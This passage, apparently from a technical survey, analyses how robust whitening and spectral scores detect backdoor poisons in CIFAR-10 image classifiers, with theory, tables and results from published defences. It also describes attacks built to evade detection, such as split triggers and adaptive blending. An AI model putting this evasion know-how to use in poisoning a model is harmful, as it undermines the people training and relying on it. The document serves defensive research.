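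| Growth as ε falls | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Tail bound | Chebyshev's inequality | Normal tails |
| Limit on the poisons' variance | At most σ² in every direction | Less than the clean variance in every direction |
| Sample size | Any, if σ² and Δ describe the actual examples | Of order d²/ε³ |

Whitening alone changes only the unit in which separation is measured. Suppose the defender knows Σ_c, the poisons vary no more than the clean data in any direction, and nothing else is known about either distribution. The lemma then applies to the whitened data with σ² = 1 and requires ρ² ≥ 6/ε, which still contains the factor 1/ε from Chebyshev's inequality. In the running example, whitening lowers the required length of a shift along the second axis from about 110 to about 11.

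Assuming normality without whitening would also leave 1/ε in the condition, because lighter tails reduce the gap the two groups need but do not improve alignment.

With both changes, the logarithm replaces 1/ε. The next table gives the separation each tail bound requires after whitening with the true clean covariance. Its last column assumes that both groups are normal with equal covariances, that the defender projects exactly along the whitened shift and centres on the clean mean, and that the goal is to reduce the poison fraction to ε³.

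| Poison fraction ε | ρ required with Chebyshev's inequality | ρ required with normal tails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 5.1 |
| 0.5% | 35 | 7.1 |
| 0.05% | 110 | 8.7 |

For 500 poisons among 5,500 examples, the same calculation with normal tails gives a threshold of 4.4. The planes labelled as birds and the cars labelled as cats had separations of at least 6.9 and 7.5. Both failed the condition of the unwhitened lemma, but they would pass this one comfortably if their representations were close to normal.

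Real representations need not be normal, but a weaker assumption still gives an intermediate result. Diakonikolas and Kane state that the filter approach achieves an error of order √ε if suitable bounds hold on the fourth moments of the clean data. The poison fraction then no longer cancels in the first part of the proof. The poison adds a variance of about ερ², and for this to match an error of order √ε, ρ² must be of order 1/√ε. Bounded fourth moments also put the deletion threshold at a distance of order ε^(−1/4), whose square is again 1/√ε. At a poison fraction of 0.05%, 1/√ε is about 45, compared with 2,000 for 1/ε and 7.6 for log(1/ε). The logarithm in the theorem therefore depends heavily on normality, but the change from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance does not.

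### A comparison of two covariance estimates

The whitened defence is also an instance of a statistical method called invariant coordinate selection. Tyler, Critchley and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant co-ordinate selection* (2009) as a way to explore data by comparing two estimates of its spread. Each estimate is a scatter matrix, a generalisation of the covariance matrix that transforms in the same way. If every point x becomes Ax + b, a scatter matrix V becomes AVAᵀ.

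*Refining Invariant Coordinate Selection via Local Projection Pursuit* (2021) describes the method as two steps, standardising the data with one scatter matrix and then computing a different one on the result. In the defence of Hayase and colleagues, the first matrix is the robust estimate Σ̂ and the second is essentially the ordinary covariance Σ. If u is an eigenvector of the whitened covariance Σ̂^(−1/2)ΣΣ̂^(−1/2) with eigenvalue λ, then b = Σ̂^(−1/2)u satisfies

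Σb = λΣ̂b.

Archimbaud (2024), in *Generalized implementation of invariant coordinate selection with positive semi-definite scatter matrices*, gives an equivalent definition in terms of a ratio. For this pair of matrices, the first direction maximises

bᵀΣb / bᵀΣ̂b,

the ordinary variance divided by the robust variance. The defence therefore looks for the direction in which the two estimates disagree most. If Σ̂ equals the clean covariance in the running example, the ratio is 100/100 = 1 on the first axis and 5.75/1 on the second. Whitening with the ordinary covariance and then recomputing it uses the same matrix twice, so the ratio is 1 everywhere. Pairing the ordinary covariance with a matrix of fourth moments gives the method that Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen used to find defective parts.

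Other robust estimates could replace the filter. One is the minimum covariance determinant, which *Tandem clustering with invariant coordinate selection* (2022) describes as among the most widely used. It is based on the subset of a chosen size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

The centre matters as well as the scatter. *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection* (2015) examines cases in which the method performs poorly because the two matrices use different centres, and recommends one centre for both. Hayase and colleagues do this by measuring the whitened data from the robust mean throughout. In the running example, measuring the variance from the clean mean instead of the joint mean raises the top value from 5.75 to about 6.

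Tyler and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the method with Fisher's. Becquart and colleagues restate it for a mixture of elliptical groups, whose surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids, as for the normal distribution. The ellipsoids must have the same shape and orientation in every group, but the groups may differ in size and in how heavy their tails are. If the group centres span q dimensions, then for any two scatter matrices V₁ and V₂, V₁⁻¹V₂ has an eigenvalue that occurs at least d − q times. If it occurs exactly d − q times, the eigenvectors for the other eigenvalues span Fisher's subspace, which contains all the directions that help separate the groups.

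The reason is easiest to see with one clean and one poisoned group, where q = 1. We can transform the data so that both groups are spherical and the shift lies along the first axis. Rotating the data around that axis doesn't change its distribution, so any scatter matrix is diagonal, with one value for the first axis and another shared by all the rest. The first axis is therefore an eigenvector of V₁⁻¹V₂, and transforming back turns it into Σ_c⁻¹Δ.

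The filter counts as a scatter matrix in this sense because it makes all its checks in whitened coordinates. So with unlimited data from such a mixture, an error in the robust estimate can change the size of the top eigenvalue but cannot tilt the direction. If the filter missed many of the poisons in the running example and estimated the variance along the second axis as 3 instead of 1, the ratio would still be 1.9, well above the 1 on the first axis. Wang and colleagues' theorem uses only the size of the estimator's error, so it must allow for the worst direction. For elliptical groups of the same shape, its condition for alignment is therefore stricter than necessary, but the condition for a gap still applies.

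Tyler's theorem does not determine whether the useful eigenvalues are the largest or the smallest, and it gives no direction if all the eigenvalues are equal. With the fourth-moment method, they are equal at a poison fraction of about 21%. With the robust and ordinary covariances, they would be equal if the poisons influenced the robust estimate as much as the ordinary one.

The usual version of the method also requires both matrices to be invertible. Archimbaud gives an example in which most of the data are constant in some direction and only the outliers vary. That direction reveals the outliers, but the robust variance there is zero, so the ratio is infinite. A common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, replaces the inverse with zero in directions of zero variance, so a defender who whitened with it would discard the direction that contains the poisons. Archimbaud considers three alternatives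 and finds a generalised singular value decomposition the most promising. It does not invert either matrix.

### Wide poisons, several groups and rare clean examples

If the poisons vary more along the shift, more of them fall short of the threshold and escape detection. With normal data, 5% poisons and ρ = 5, about 0.7% of the poisons escape when their variance along the shift equals the clean variance, and about 10% escape when it is four times as large.

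If the poisons vary widely in some other direction, the top singular vector may no longer point along the shift. Suppose the poisons in the running example have 100 times the clean variance along the first axis. The whitened variance there is 0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, just above the 5.75 on the second axis, so the top singular vector is the first axis. The algorithm still deletes about 83% of the poisons, even though they violate the theorem's assumptions, because most of them lie far out on one side or the other. Archimbaud's example is an extreme case, because its outliers have the same mean as the rest of the data and differ only in spread.

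An attacker can spread poisons widely by using several triggers. Suppose that two equal groups of poisons have whitened shifts of length 10 at right angles to each other. Each group adds about half as much variance as all the poisons would if they shared one shift. If each group has the clean covariance, the poisons together have a variance of 51 along the line between the group means, so ξ is far above 1. The two largest whitened variances are 3.5 and about 3.4, and small estimation errors can turn the top singular vector anywhere within the plane of the two shifts. If it points along one shift, the other group's mean projects onto the clean mean and that group's poisons go undetected. The remedy in principle, given by Tyler's theorem, is to keep as many directions as the group centres span.

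For this reason, the quantum entropy score of Hayase and colleagues spreads its weight over several directions. They compared several settings of its parameter β, including the two extremes, which use only squared length or only the top direction. The table shows how many poisons remained after filtering in three attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Triggers | Poisons | Left with squared length | Left with β = 4 | Left with top direction alone |
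|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

These results only partly fit the theory. Wang and colleagues analyse the score that uses only the top direction. That score did worst in two of the three attacks, including the one with a single trigger, but matched the best setting against three triggers. The number of triggers evidently does not determine how many directions the poisons occupy in a trained network, and poisons with a single trigger may not form the compact normal group that the theorem assumes.

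Groups within the clean data interfere less with detection after whitening. If a class consists of two equal halves, the distance between them contributes to the clean covariance. The filter should not remove either half, because an even split makes the quadratic function along that direction vary less than it would for normally distributed data. Whitening then reduces the variance along the split to 1, so the split no longer obscures the poisons.

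Rare clean examples are harder to handle, since a small clean group far from the rest adds variance just as poisons do. Diakonikolas and colleagues met this problem when they added artificial noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Their filter removed most of the noise, but it also removed some of the real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, and the researchers consider it reasonable for any robust algorithm to treat those four as outliers.

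## CIFAR-10 attacks scored with and without whitening

If the poisons' mean shift lies in a direction where the clean data vary little, the unwhitened score should fail once the poisons are too few to add much variance, while robust whitening should still expose them. Results from Hayase and colleagues test this prediction, because they scored the same CIFAR-10 attacks without whitening, with ordinary whitening and with robust whitening. They do not report ‖Δ‖ or ρ for these attacks, but the number of poisons each score removed gives some idea of both.

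### The attacks

In the main experiments, the target label was "deer", which has 5,000 clean training images, and most of the poisons were pictures of trucks. Hayase and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet once on each poisoned data set and recorded a representation of 4,096 numbers for every image labelled "deer". They then used each score to delete 1.5 times as many examples as there were poisons. Random deletion would remove about 68 of 500 poisons, 18 of 250 or 5 of 125.

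One group of attacks uses a single altered pixel as the trigger, and another adds a faint periodic signal, a wave pattern across the whole image. A third group uses altered pictures of deer that are correctly labeled, so a person comparing images with labels would find nothing wrong. The periodic signal works better than the pixel when there are few poisons. With 125 poisons, it worked 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the pixel.

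Hayase and colleagues also tested attacks that divide the poisoned images among several triggers and apply all the triggers together at test time. With 250 poisoned images divided among three single-pixel triggers, one pixel alone worked 50% of the time and all three together worked 91%.

Splitting the poisons among several triggers shortens the mean shift. Suppose there are m groups of equal size whose shifts have the same length a and are perpendicular to one another. The overall shift Δ is the average of these shifts, so it has length a/√m and adds variance ε(1−ε)a²/m. The Mahalanobis separation also falls by a factor of √m if the shifts have equal lengths and are perpendicular after whitening. Differences between the groups add variance εa²/m in each of the other m − 1 directions that the shifts span. With 500 poisons, a single trigger would add 0.083a² along one direction. Three triggers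 would add 0.028a² along Δ and 0.030a² along each of two other directions, so the total hardly changes, but no single direction gets much more than a third of it.

For a score that uses only the top singular vector, splitting the poisons among several pixels should therefore have much the same effect as using fewer poisons, and the unwhitened results are consistent with this. That score removed 41% of 250 poisons with one pixel and 34% of 500 with two, which is also 250 per pixel. At 125 per pixel, it removed none of 125 poisons with one pixel and 9 of 250 with two. When 500 poisons were split among three pixels, about 167 each, it removed 29%.

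### Three scores on the same attacks

The table gives the number of poisons removed without whitening, with ordinary whitening and with robust whitening, in that order.

| Attack | 500 poisons | 250 poisons | 125 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 471 / 471 / 500 | 131 / 203 / 249 | 0 / 51 / 124 |
| Three pixels | 153 / 336 / 490 | 0 / 119 / 245 | 0 / 37 / 123 |
| One periodic signal | 19 / 421 / 493 | 2 / 105 / 248 | 0 / 67 / 124 |
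| Two periodic signals | 457 / 407 / 493 | 10 / 115 / 248 | 0 / 0 / 124 |
| Correct labels, perturbed images | 500 / 500 / 500 | 250 / 250 / 250 | 1 / 125 / 125 |
| Correct labels, generated images | 500 / 500 / 500 | 246 / 239 / 250 | 79 / 124 / 125 |

All three versions first reduce the number of dimensions and then use the quantum entropy score, which spreads its weight over several directions. The unwhitened version therefore differs slightly from the algorithm of Tran and colleagues, and it removed 131 of the 250 one-pixel poisons where theirs removed 103.

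With one pixel and 500 poisons, whitening makes little difference. With fewer poisons, the advantage of robust whitening over no whitening grows from 6% of the poisons to 47% and then to 99%. Robust whitening finds nearly all the poisons in the same representations, so the poisoned and clean representations must be far apart in some direction. The alignment requirement fails because the unwhitened score gives that direction too little weight.

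The failure also implies an upper bound on the length of the shift, because under the alignment condition for the simple case, the top singular vector misses the shift only if ‖Δ‖² is at most λ_1/(ε(1−ε)). For 500, 250 and 125 poisons, the bound on ‖Δ‖ is 3.5, 4.7 and 6.5 times the clean standard deviation in the widest direction. The unwhitened score can therefore miss 125 poisons even when their Euclidean separation is large by most standards.

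The unwhitened score fails against the periodic signal even with 500 poisons, although the trigger worked 98% of the time. The score removed 731 clean images and 19 poisons, compared with the 68 poisons expected from random deletion, so the poisons must lie closer to the centre than the clean images do along the directions that the score favours. Shuaiqi Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which the unwhitened defence raises the poison fraction for this reason, and here it happens in a trained network. The fraction rose from 9.1% to 10.1%, and the trigger still worked 98% of the time after retraining.

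Ordinary whitening usually does better than no whitening, although the quantum entropy score is then undefined in theory and depends on how it is implemented. For example, if the whitening step divides by n − 1 to compute the covariance and the scoring step divides by n, the score reduces exactly to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which keeps some of the signal despite masking.

Masking caps the squared distance at 10 for 500 poisons and at 40 for 125, so masking should become less severe as the poisons become fewer. But the share of one-pixel poisons that ordinary whitening removed fell from 94% to 81% and then 41%. A likely reason is that the network learned the trigger less well from fewer examples and moved the poisons a shorter distance. The deletion budget also shrinks with the number of poisons, so a few unusual clean images can use up a larger share of it. With the single periodic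 signal, which remained effective at 125 poisons, whitening removed 84%, 42% and 54% of the poisons.

Robust whitening removed at least 98% of the poisons in every case in the table. Going from 500 to 125 poisons raises the separation required by Tran and colleagues' unwhitened lemma by 93%, but raises the √log(1/ε) term in the condition for robust whitening by only 24%. These results are consistent with this difference but do not confirm the logarithm, because robust whitening removed nearly all the poisons in every case. In one-pixel attacks, it also removed 59 of 62 poisons and 30 of 31. It removed none of 15, but 15 poisons did not produce a working backdoor, so the network may not have separated them from the clean images.

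### Evidence that the shift lies in low-variance directions

The removal counts suggest that the shift lies in a low-variance direction, and plots of the representations show this more directly. For 125 poisons divided among three pixels, Hayase and colleagues plotted the length of each representation, its projection on the top singular vector, and the same projection after robust whitening. Only the last plot separates the poisons from the clean data, and its scores extend to about 15 standard deviations of the clean data.

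In the same three plots for the raw images, the projections after whitening extend only to about 4, roughly where the most extreme of 5,000 normally distributed clean images would fall. Whitening therefore exposes a separation that the network has already created, but it cannot create one that the raw images lack.

With 250 poisons and two pixels, the representations vary less in the plane that separates the poisons than along the top two singular vectors. This suggests that the ratio λ_1/λ_u is large, which makes the unwhitened score fail, although Hayase and colleagues do not give the variances as numbers.

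In another set of plots, with 500 poisons and three pixels, the poisons overlap with the clean images along all of the top eight singular vectors before whitening, so a defender who checked a few more directions would still have missed them. Whitening with the true clean covariance, which the researchers could compute because they knew which images were poisoned, separates the poisons along the top direction. Whitening with the robust estimate gives a similar result, so the estimate's errors matter little here.

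The whitened poisons do not always form the compact group that the theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes. In the one-pixel attack with 500 poisons, their variance in some directions was on the order of a hundred times the clean variance, far more than the theorem allows. The top singular vector was 35.7 degrees from the mean shift. Projecting onto it still preserves 81% of the distance between the means, so misalignment alone does not explain why this direction missed 118 of the poisons. Their wide spread probably placed many of them near the clean mean along that direction. The full SPECTRE defence still removed all 500.

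### Rows that do not follow the pattern

When the poisoned images are perturbed but correctly labeled, the unwhitened score removes every poison if there are 500 or 250, but only one if there are 125. The alignment condition can produce such an abrupt change. Halving the number of poisons nearly halves the variance they add, and if that variance falls from just above the amount needed to just below it, the top singular vector switches to a different direction. Ordinary whitening still removes all 125 poisons, so they were far from the clean images relative to the clean spread.

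These rows also show that whitening is sometimes unnecessary. If the network responds strongly enough to the trigger, the shift dominates the variance whatever its direction. A defender cannot tell from the type of attack whether this will happen. The unwhitened score removed all 250 perturbed images but almost none of the 250 images with a periodic signal, although both triggers worked more than 90% of the time.

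In two cases, ordinary whitening did worse than no whitening. In one of them, with two periodic signals and 500 poisons, ordinary whitening removed 407 poisons and the unwhitened score removed 457. Ordinary whitening did about as well as it had with one signal, when it removed 421, but the unwhitened score did surprisingly well, since it had removed only 19 with one signal.

Part of the explanation is that the quantum entropy score uses several directions. On the same attack, the top singular vector alone removed 176 poisons, which suggests that the two groups added substantial variance in more than one direction. But 176 is still far more than 19, although the simple model of perpendicular shifts predicts that splitting the poisons makes them harder to find. The network may have responded more strongly to the second signal than to the first. Each attack had only one training run, so the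 result could also reflect chance differences in training. In the other case, with generated images and 250 poisons, the difference is only 239 against 246.

### Where robust whitening also fails

Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes. In the single-pixel attacks, robust whitening removed at least 493 of 500 poisons for every pair, and at least 118 when there were 125. When 125 poisons were divided among three pixels, it removed at least 108 for four pairs, but only 47, 27, 1, 0 and 0 for the other five.

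Some of these missed poisons produced working backdoors. For dogs labelled as cats, the three pixels together worked 53% of the time before the defence. The defence removed one poison, and after retraining the same trigger worked 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. If so, neither Euclidean nor Mahalanobis separation at that layer would be large. But without a measurement of ρ, an inaccurate covariance estimate or a poor choice of retained dimension could also explain the failures.

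Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed two attacks, Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch, to prevent separation. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* compares them with six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisons in each. The table gives averages over three runs. The silhouette score measures how much closer examples lie to their own group than to the other.

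| | Six ordinary attacks | Adaptive Blend | Adaptive Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger success before defence | 89–99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Poisons removed, unwhitened score | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Poisons removed, SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Silhouette score | 0.26–0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The results for the ordinary attacks agree with those of Hayase and colleagues. SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisons when one of the six ordinary attacks used only 50. Whitening gives no advantage against the adaptive attacks. Adaptive Patch shows that a trigger can work almost every time without moving the poisons far from the clean images, so attack success is not a reliable guide to separation.

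The comparison between the two defences isn't quite even, because the unwhitened score deleted about 4.5% of all clean images and SPECTRE only 0.5%. We would expect this difference if the first deleted examples from all ten classes and the second from only one. If SPECTRE chose the wrong class, it would remove no poisons however well separated they were, so a removal rate of exactly 0% doesn't necessarily mean that ρ was small.

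When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the best linear boundary between poisoned and clean representations, the adaptive attacks left the two groups much closer than ordinary attacks did, but still separated. As they strengthened the part of Adaptive Blend that suppresses separation, the share of poisons that SPECTRE removed fell from 67% to zero, but trigger success also fell, from 89% to 74%. With 1,000 poisons, the adaptive attacks became much easier to detect.

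A recent evaluation suggests that a defender with some trusted data can recover more of the remaining signal. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve attacks, including Adaptive Blend, on CIFAR-10, and most of them on two image collections with more classes. Its method uses 30 known clean images per class. It reconstructs each representation as closely as possible from a mixture of clean ones, subtracts the reconstruction, and looks for a shift that many of the remainders share. This method tries to subtract the clean variation that whitening rescales.

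On each data set, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisons on average, with fewer than 2% false alarms. Its detection rate was higher than that of all eight other methods, including SPECTRE, for which the researchers supplied the target class and the number of poisons. Since the CIFAR-10 average covers twelve attacks, SCR must have found more than 94% of the poisons in each one. The result does not directly overturn that of Qi and colleagues, because most attacks in the newer tests poisoned 1% or 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 or 2,500 images, compared with the 150 that Qi and colleagues used.

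Both separations are also close to zero when two groups have nearly the same mean but differ in other ways. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, studied attacks that give every image its own trigger. They tested SCAn, a detector that looks for two groups with different means and the same covariance, and showed that its test amounts to a weighted Mahalanobis distance. On traffic signs, SCAn's F1 score for identifying poisoned classes, which combines missed classes and false alarms, fell from 96% with a fixed trigger to 37% with varying ones. Their own detector also compares products of pairs of features, which reflect the covariance as well as the mean. It scored 91% on the varying triggers.

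Ma and colleagues argue that the same weakness affects SPECTRE, but they did not include it in this comparison. Qi and colleagues tested SPECTRE against an attack of this kind, using the same published method, and it removed 99.8% of the poisons. The difference may arise because the attacker in Ma and colleagues' experiments trains the trigger generator together with the classifier, while the attacker in Qi and colleagues' experiments only supplies training examples.

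### Failures that do not show a lack of separation

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) applied the unwhitened score to poisons that have correct labels and no visible trigger. For each of ten pairs of classes, they mixed 100 poisons with 800 clean images and deleted the 135 examples with the highest scores. The deleted examples included 55 poisons for one pair, 8 for another and none for the other eight pairs. Saha et al. attribute the missed poisons to a lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images.

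Saha and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for the zeros. If the two groups were indistinguishable, deleting 135 of 900 examples would remove about 15 poisons on average, and the chance of removing none would be less than one in a million. The poisons must therefore vary less than the clean images along the top singular vector, or lie closer to the centre. Either is compatible with a large Mahalanobis separation in another direction, but they did not test whitening. They also trained only the last layer of the network in the main attack experiments, so training could not amplify the trigger in the earlier layers.

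The same reasoning applies to the faint, correctly labelled attack in *Checkerboard*. Yang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the unwhitened score flagged none of the attack's poisons but 15% of the clean images. They conclude that the poisons do not form a sufficiently distinct group, but if they were thoroughly mixed with the clean images, the score should have flagged about 15% of the poisons too.

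The unwhitened score can also fail because there are too many poisons. For a re-evaluation in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Tamang ranked each image's score within its own class, then compared the poisons' ranks with those of clean images from all ten classes. The probability that a random poison ranked higher than a random clean image was 0.93, 0.81 and 0.55 at these three rates. The highest possible values were about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78, because a larger group of poisons also fills lower ranks, even if every poison outscores every clean image in its class. The score therefore worked well at 1% and 5% and failed only at 10%, where the trigger worked 97% of the time.

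The three poisoning rates correspond to ε of about 9%, 33% and 50% in the target class. The added variance is greatest at 50%, so the top singular vector should align more easily with the shift. But the joint mean then lies halfway between the two groups, so squaring the projections gives both groups similar scores. A large Euclidean or Mahalanobis separation would not prevent this. Robust whitening could not solve it either, because an estimator cannot tell which half of the class is clean.

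In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both defences on distilled data sets, again with half of the target class poisoned. Distillation replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images, typically ten per class in their experiments. The poisoned images had a lower average unwhitened score than the clean ones in 11 of 16 combinations of data set, network and distillation method. SPECTRE's accuracy ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE is unreliable against their attack, but so few images could not provide a useful covariance estimate even if all were clean.

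## Five thousand examples in 4,096 dimensions

The robust whitening theorem states its condition in terms of ρ, but it applies only when the defender has enough data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Hayase and colleagues had about 5,000 examples with the target label, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. A covariance matrix in d = 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the robust estimator's guarantee requires on the order of d² examples, or about 17 million. With so little data, the separation a defender needs also depends on how many directions the defender uses.

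### Errors that whitening magnifies

Suppose that 5,000 clean representations are normally distributed with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions. Their sample covariance would still have eigenvalues far from 1. For n examples in k dimensions, when both numbers are large, the eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √(k/n))² to (1 + √(k/n))², a classical result restated in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005). Here the range is 0.009 to 3.6. With k = 60 and the same n, it is only 0.79 to 1.23.

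Whitening divides by these estimates, so the underestimated variances cause the largest errors. In the direction where the sample variance is 0.009, the true variance is still 1, and whitening turns it into about 111. A defender who used this covariance to whiten a second clean sample would therefore find very large variances in some directions. For a second sample of 5,125 examples, a formula in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application* (Wang and Yao, 2015) gives a largest variance of about 120, compared with 1.36 in 60 dimensions.

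The same error makes clean examples look like outliers if they are left out of the covariance estimate. For normal data, the squared Mahalanobis distances of the 5,000 examples used for the estimate average 4,096. For a new clean example, the average is nk/(n − k − 1), or about 22,700. So if a filter wrongly dropped some clean examples and the covariance was re-estimated without them, they would look very distant. In 60 dimensions the two averages are 60 and 60.7, so the effect almost disappears.

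### Full distance and single direction

Even with a perfect covariance estimate, the defender faces a second difficulty, which depends on how they use the whitened data. They could score each example by its full squared distance from the clean mean. For normally distributed clean data, this score averages k, with a standard deviation of √(2k). If the poisons have the same covariance, their scores average k + ρ².

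With ρ = 10 and k = 60, the poisons average 160 and the clean examples average 60, with a clean standard deviation of 11. With k = 4,096, the averages are 4,196 and 4,096, and the clean standard deviation is 91. If 125 of 5,125 examples were poisons and the defender deleted the 188 with the largest distances, this would remove nearly all the poisons in 60 dimensions but only about 29 of the 125 in 4,096 dimensions.

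The extra dimensions contribute random variation but no separation. Proposition 1 of Archimbaud and colleagues shows that this also holds for several clusters of outliers, with either ordinary or robust distances. Robust estimation therefore leaves this noise in place, although it does remove masking.

Scoring only along the direction that separates the groups avoids the noise from the other dimensions. In a simulated design from Archimbaud and colleagues, the outliers lie six standard deviations away along the narrowest direction. If the true mean and covariance were known, a cutoff on the full Mahalanobis distance that flags 2% of clean points would catch nearly all the outliers in 6 dimensions, but only about 80% in 50. A cutoff along the narrowest direction alone that also flags 2% of clean points would catch practically all of them, however many other dimensions there were.

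Their simulations also show how much detection worsens when the direction is unknown. The table gives the average share detected of the 20 outliers among 1,000 points, over the same five designs. The method in the middle two rows compares a robust covariance with the ordinary one, as Hayase and colleagues' defence does.

| Information available | 6 dimensions | 25 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
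| True directions of the outliers | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Number of directions only | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| Neither | 97% | 93% | 77% |
| None used: full robust distance | 97% | 91% | 75% |

When the true directions are known, detection hardly depends on the dimension. By 50 dimensions, estimating both the directions and their number removes most of the advantage over the full distance, although the full distance flags about twice as many regular points.

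### When the data reveal the direction

A defender who knows Σ_c exactly and has unlimited data can find the direction of the shift for any ρ above zero, because the whitened variance along it is 1 + ε(1−ε)ρ². In a finite sample, random variation produces eigenvalues up to (1 + √(k/n))², so a small added variance cannot be distinguished from them.

Baik and colleagues identified a sharp threshold. The top sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if some true variance exceeds 1 + √(k/n), so the defender needs

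ε(1−ε)ρ² > √(k/n).

A short review in *Data Field Theory* (2026) explains that below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays in the bulk with the others, whose eigenvectors are spread over many directions. The top singular vector is then almost unrelated to the shift.

Baik and colleagues proved their result for complex-valued normal data and conjectured that real data have the same threshold. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved the conjecture when the variance is raised in one direction, which corresponds to a single mean shift. A mixture of clean and poisoned examples is not normal along the shift, but Wang and Yao show that such thresholds also hold for non-normal data with suitably bounded moments.

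Wang and Yao's main theorem covers a defender who has to estimate the whitening matrix from a separate clean sample of n_c examples. With y = k/n_c and c = k/n, the variance along the shift must exceed

(1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y).

As n_c grows, y goes to zero and the threshold returns to 1 + √(k/n). When k is close to n_c, the denominator is small and the threshold becomes very high. The next table gives the smallest ρ at which the top singular vector begins to turn towards the shift. All columns assume 5,000 clean examples in the class, and the last two assume another 5,000 for estimating Σ_c.

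| Poisons | Σ_c known, k = 60 | Σ_c known, k = 4,096 | Σ_c estimated, k = 60 | Σ_c estimated, k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| 250 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| 125 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 20.5 |

Estimating the covariance raises the required separation only slightly in 60 dimensions but more than triples it in 4,096. A real defender has no separate clean sample and estimates Σ_c from the contaminated examples, so the last two columns show only roughly how large the effect is.

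Even above the threshold, the top singular vector aligns imperfectly with the shift. With 125 poisons, ρ = 10 and a known Σ_c, the corresponding result for eigenvectors implies an angle between them of about 37 degrees in 4,096 dimensions and about 5 degrees in 60.

When poisons are rare, ε(1−ε) is close to the number of poisons P divided by n, so the condition for a known Σ_c becomes

ρ² > √(kn)/P.

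More poisons make the direction easier to find because they all pull the top singular vector toward it. If P stays fixed, adding clean examples makes it harder to find. Quadrupling them raises the required ρ by about 40%, although it would also improve the covariance estimate.

The full distance scores each example separately, so additional poisons don't improve it, and it can be the better choice when there are very few. With 15 poisons in 4,096 dimensions, the direction begins to appear only at ρ = 17.4. At that separation, the full distance would already rank a random poison above a random clean example about 99% of the time.

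### Keeping fewer directions

Hayase and colleagues project the representations onto the top k principal directions of the contaminated data before estimating the covariance. This makes the estimate much more reliable, but it can also remove the shift. In the running example, with clean variances of 100 and 1 and a shift of (0, 10), keeping only the top direction would remove the second axis and reduce the Mahalanobis separation from 10 to 0.

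A condition on Euclidean separation therefore remains, though a weaker one. If the shift lies along an eigenvector of Σ_c and both groups have the same covariance, the projection keeps it only when

λ_u + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > λ_k,

where λ_k is the k-th largest clean variance among the other directions. The unwhitened score needs the left side to exceed the largest clean variance. Keeping 60 directions lowers the bar to the sixtieth largest, and only the directions that clear it benefit from whitening.

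The defence of Hayase and colleagues needs different values of k for two of the attacks they tested. With 500 correctly labelled poisons made by an image generator, it works well up to about k = 55 and can fail completely at 60. With 31 poisons split between two trigger pixels, it needs k of at least 85. The condition above would suggest this second requirement, because 31 poisons add only about 0.6% of ‖Δ‖² to the variance, compared with 8% for 500.

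The failure at 60 has a different cause, because going from 55 to 60 directions raises √(k/n) by only about 4%, too little to explain a sudden collapse. Hayase and colleagues attribute such failures to heavy-tailed clean data in the lower principal directions, which distort the robust estimator's results. The estimator also has too little data well before k reaches 4,096. It searches for the quadratic function with the greatest variance. At k = 60, there are 1,830 independent functions to compare, but only 2,750 differences between pairs of examples from which to estimate their variances.

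The defender can't count how many poisons each value of k removes, so Hayase and colleagues choose k by a score. For each candidate k, they run the whole defence, then whiten all the examples with the covariance of those that remain after the deletions. They choose the k with the highest mean quantum entropy score. If the deletions included the poisons, the remaining examples should give a nearly clean covariance, and the poisons should score very high under it. The table shows the share of poisons removed across their attacks.

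| Choice of k | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest mean score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k, chosen with knowledge of the poisons | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The automatic choice is nearly as good as the best possible one. However, the table must leave out some attacks, because in some runs with other pairs of classes the defence removed no poisons. The rule also has to work with small differences when the attack is weak. With 31 poisons, the mean score ranged only from about 1.2 to 1.6. Restricting the search to small k probably helps, since in thousands of dimensions any deleted examples, clean or poisoned, would score high under a covariance that excluded them.

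Hayase and colleagues also tried choosing the subspace with robust principal component analysis, and they tried choosing it on one half of the data for use on the other. Neither change improved the results. A robust choice of subspace would remove the variance that the poisons contribute, and that variance may be what keeps their direction among the top k.

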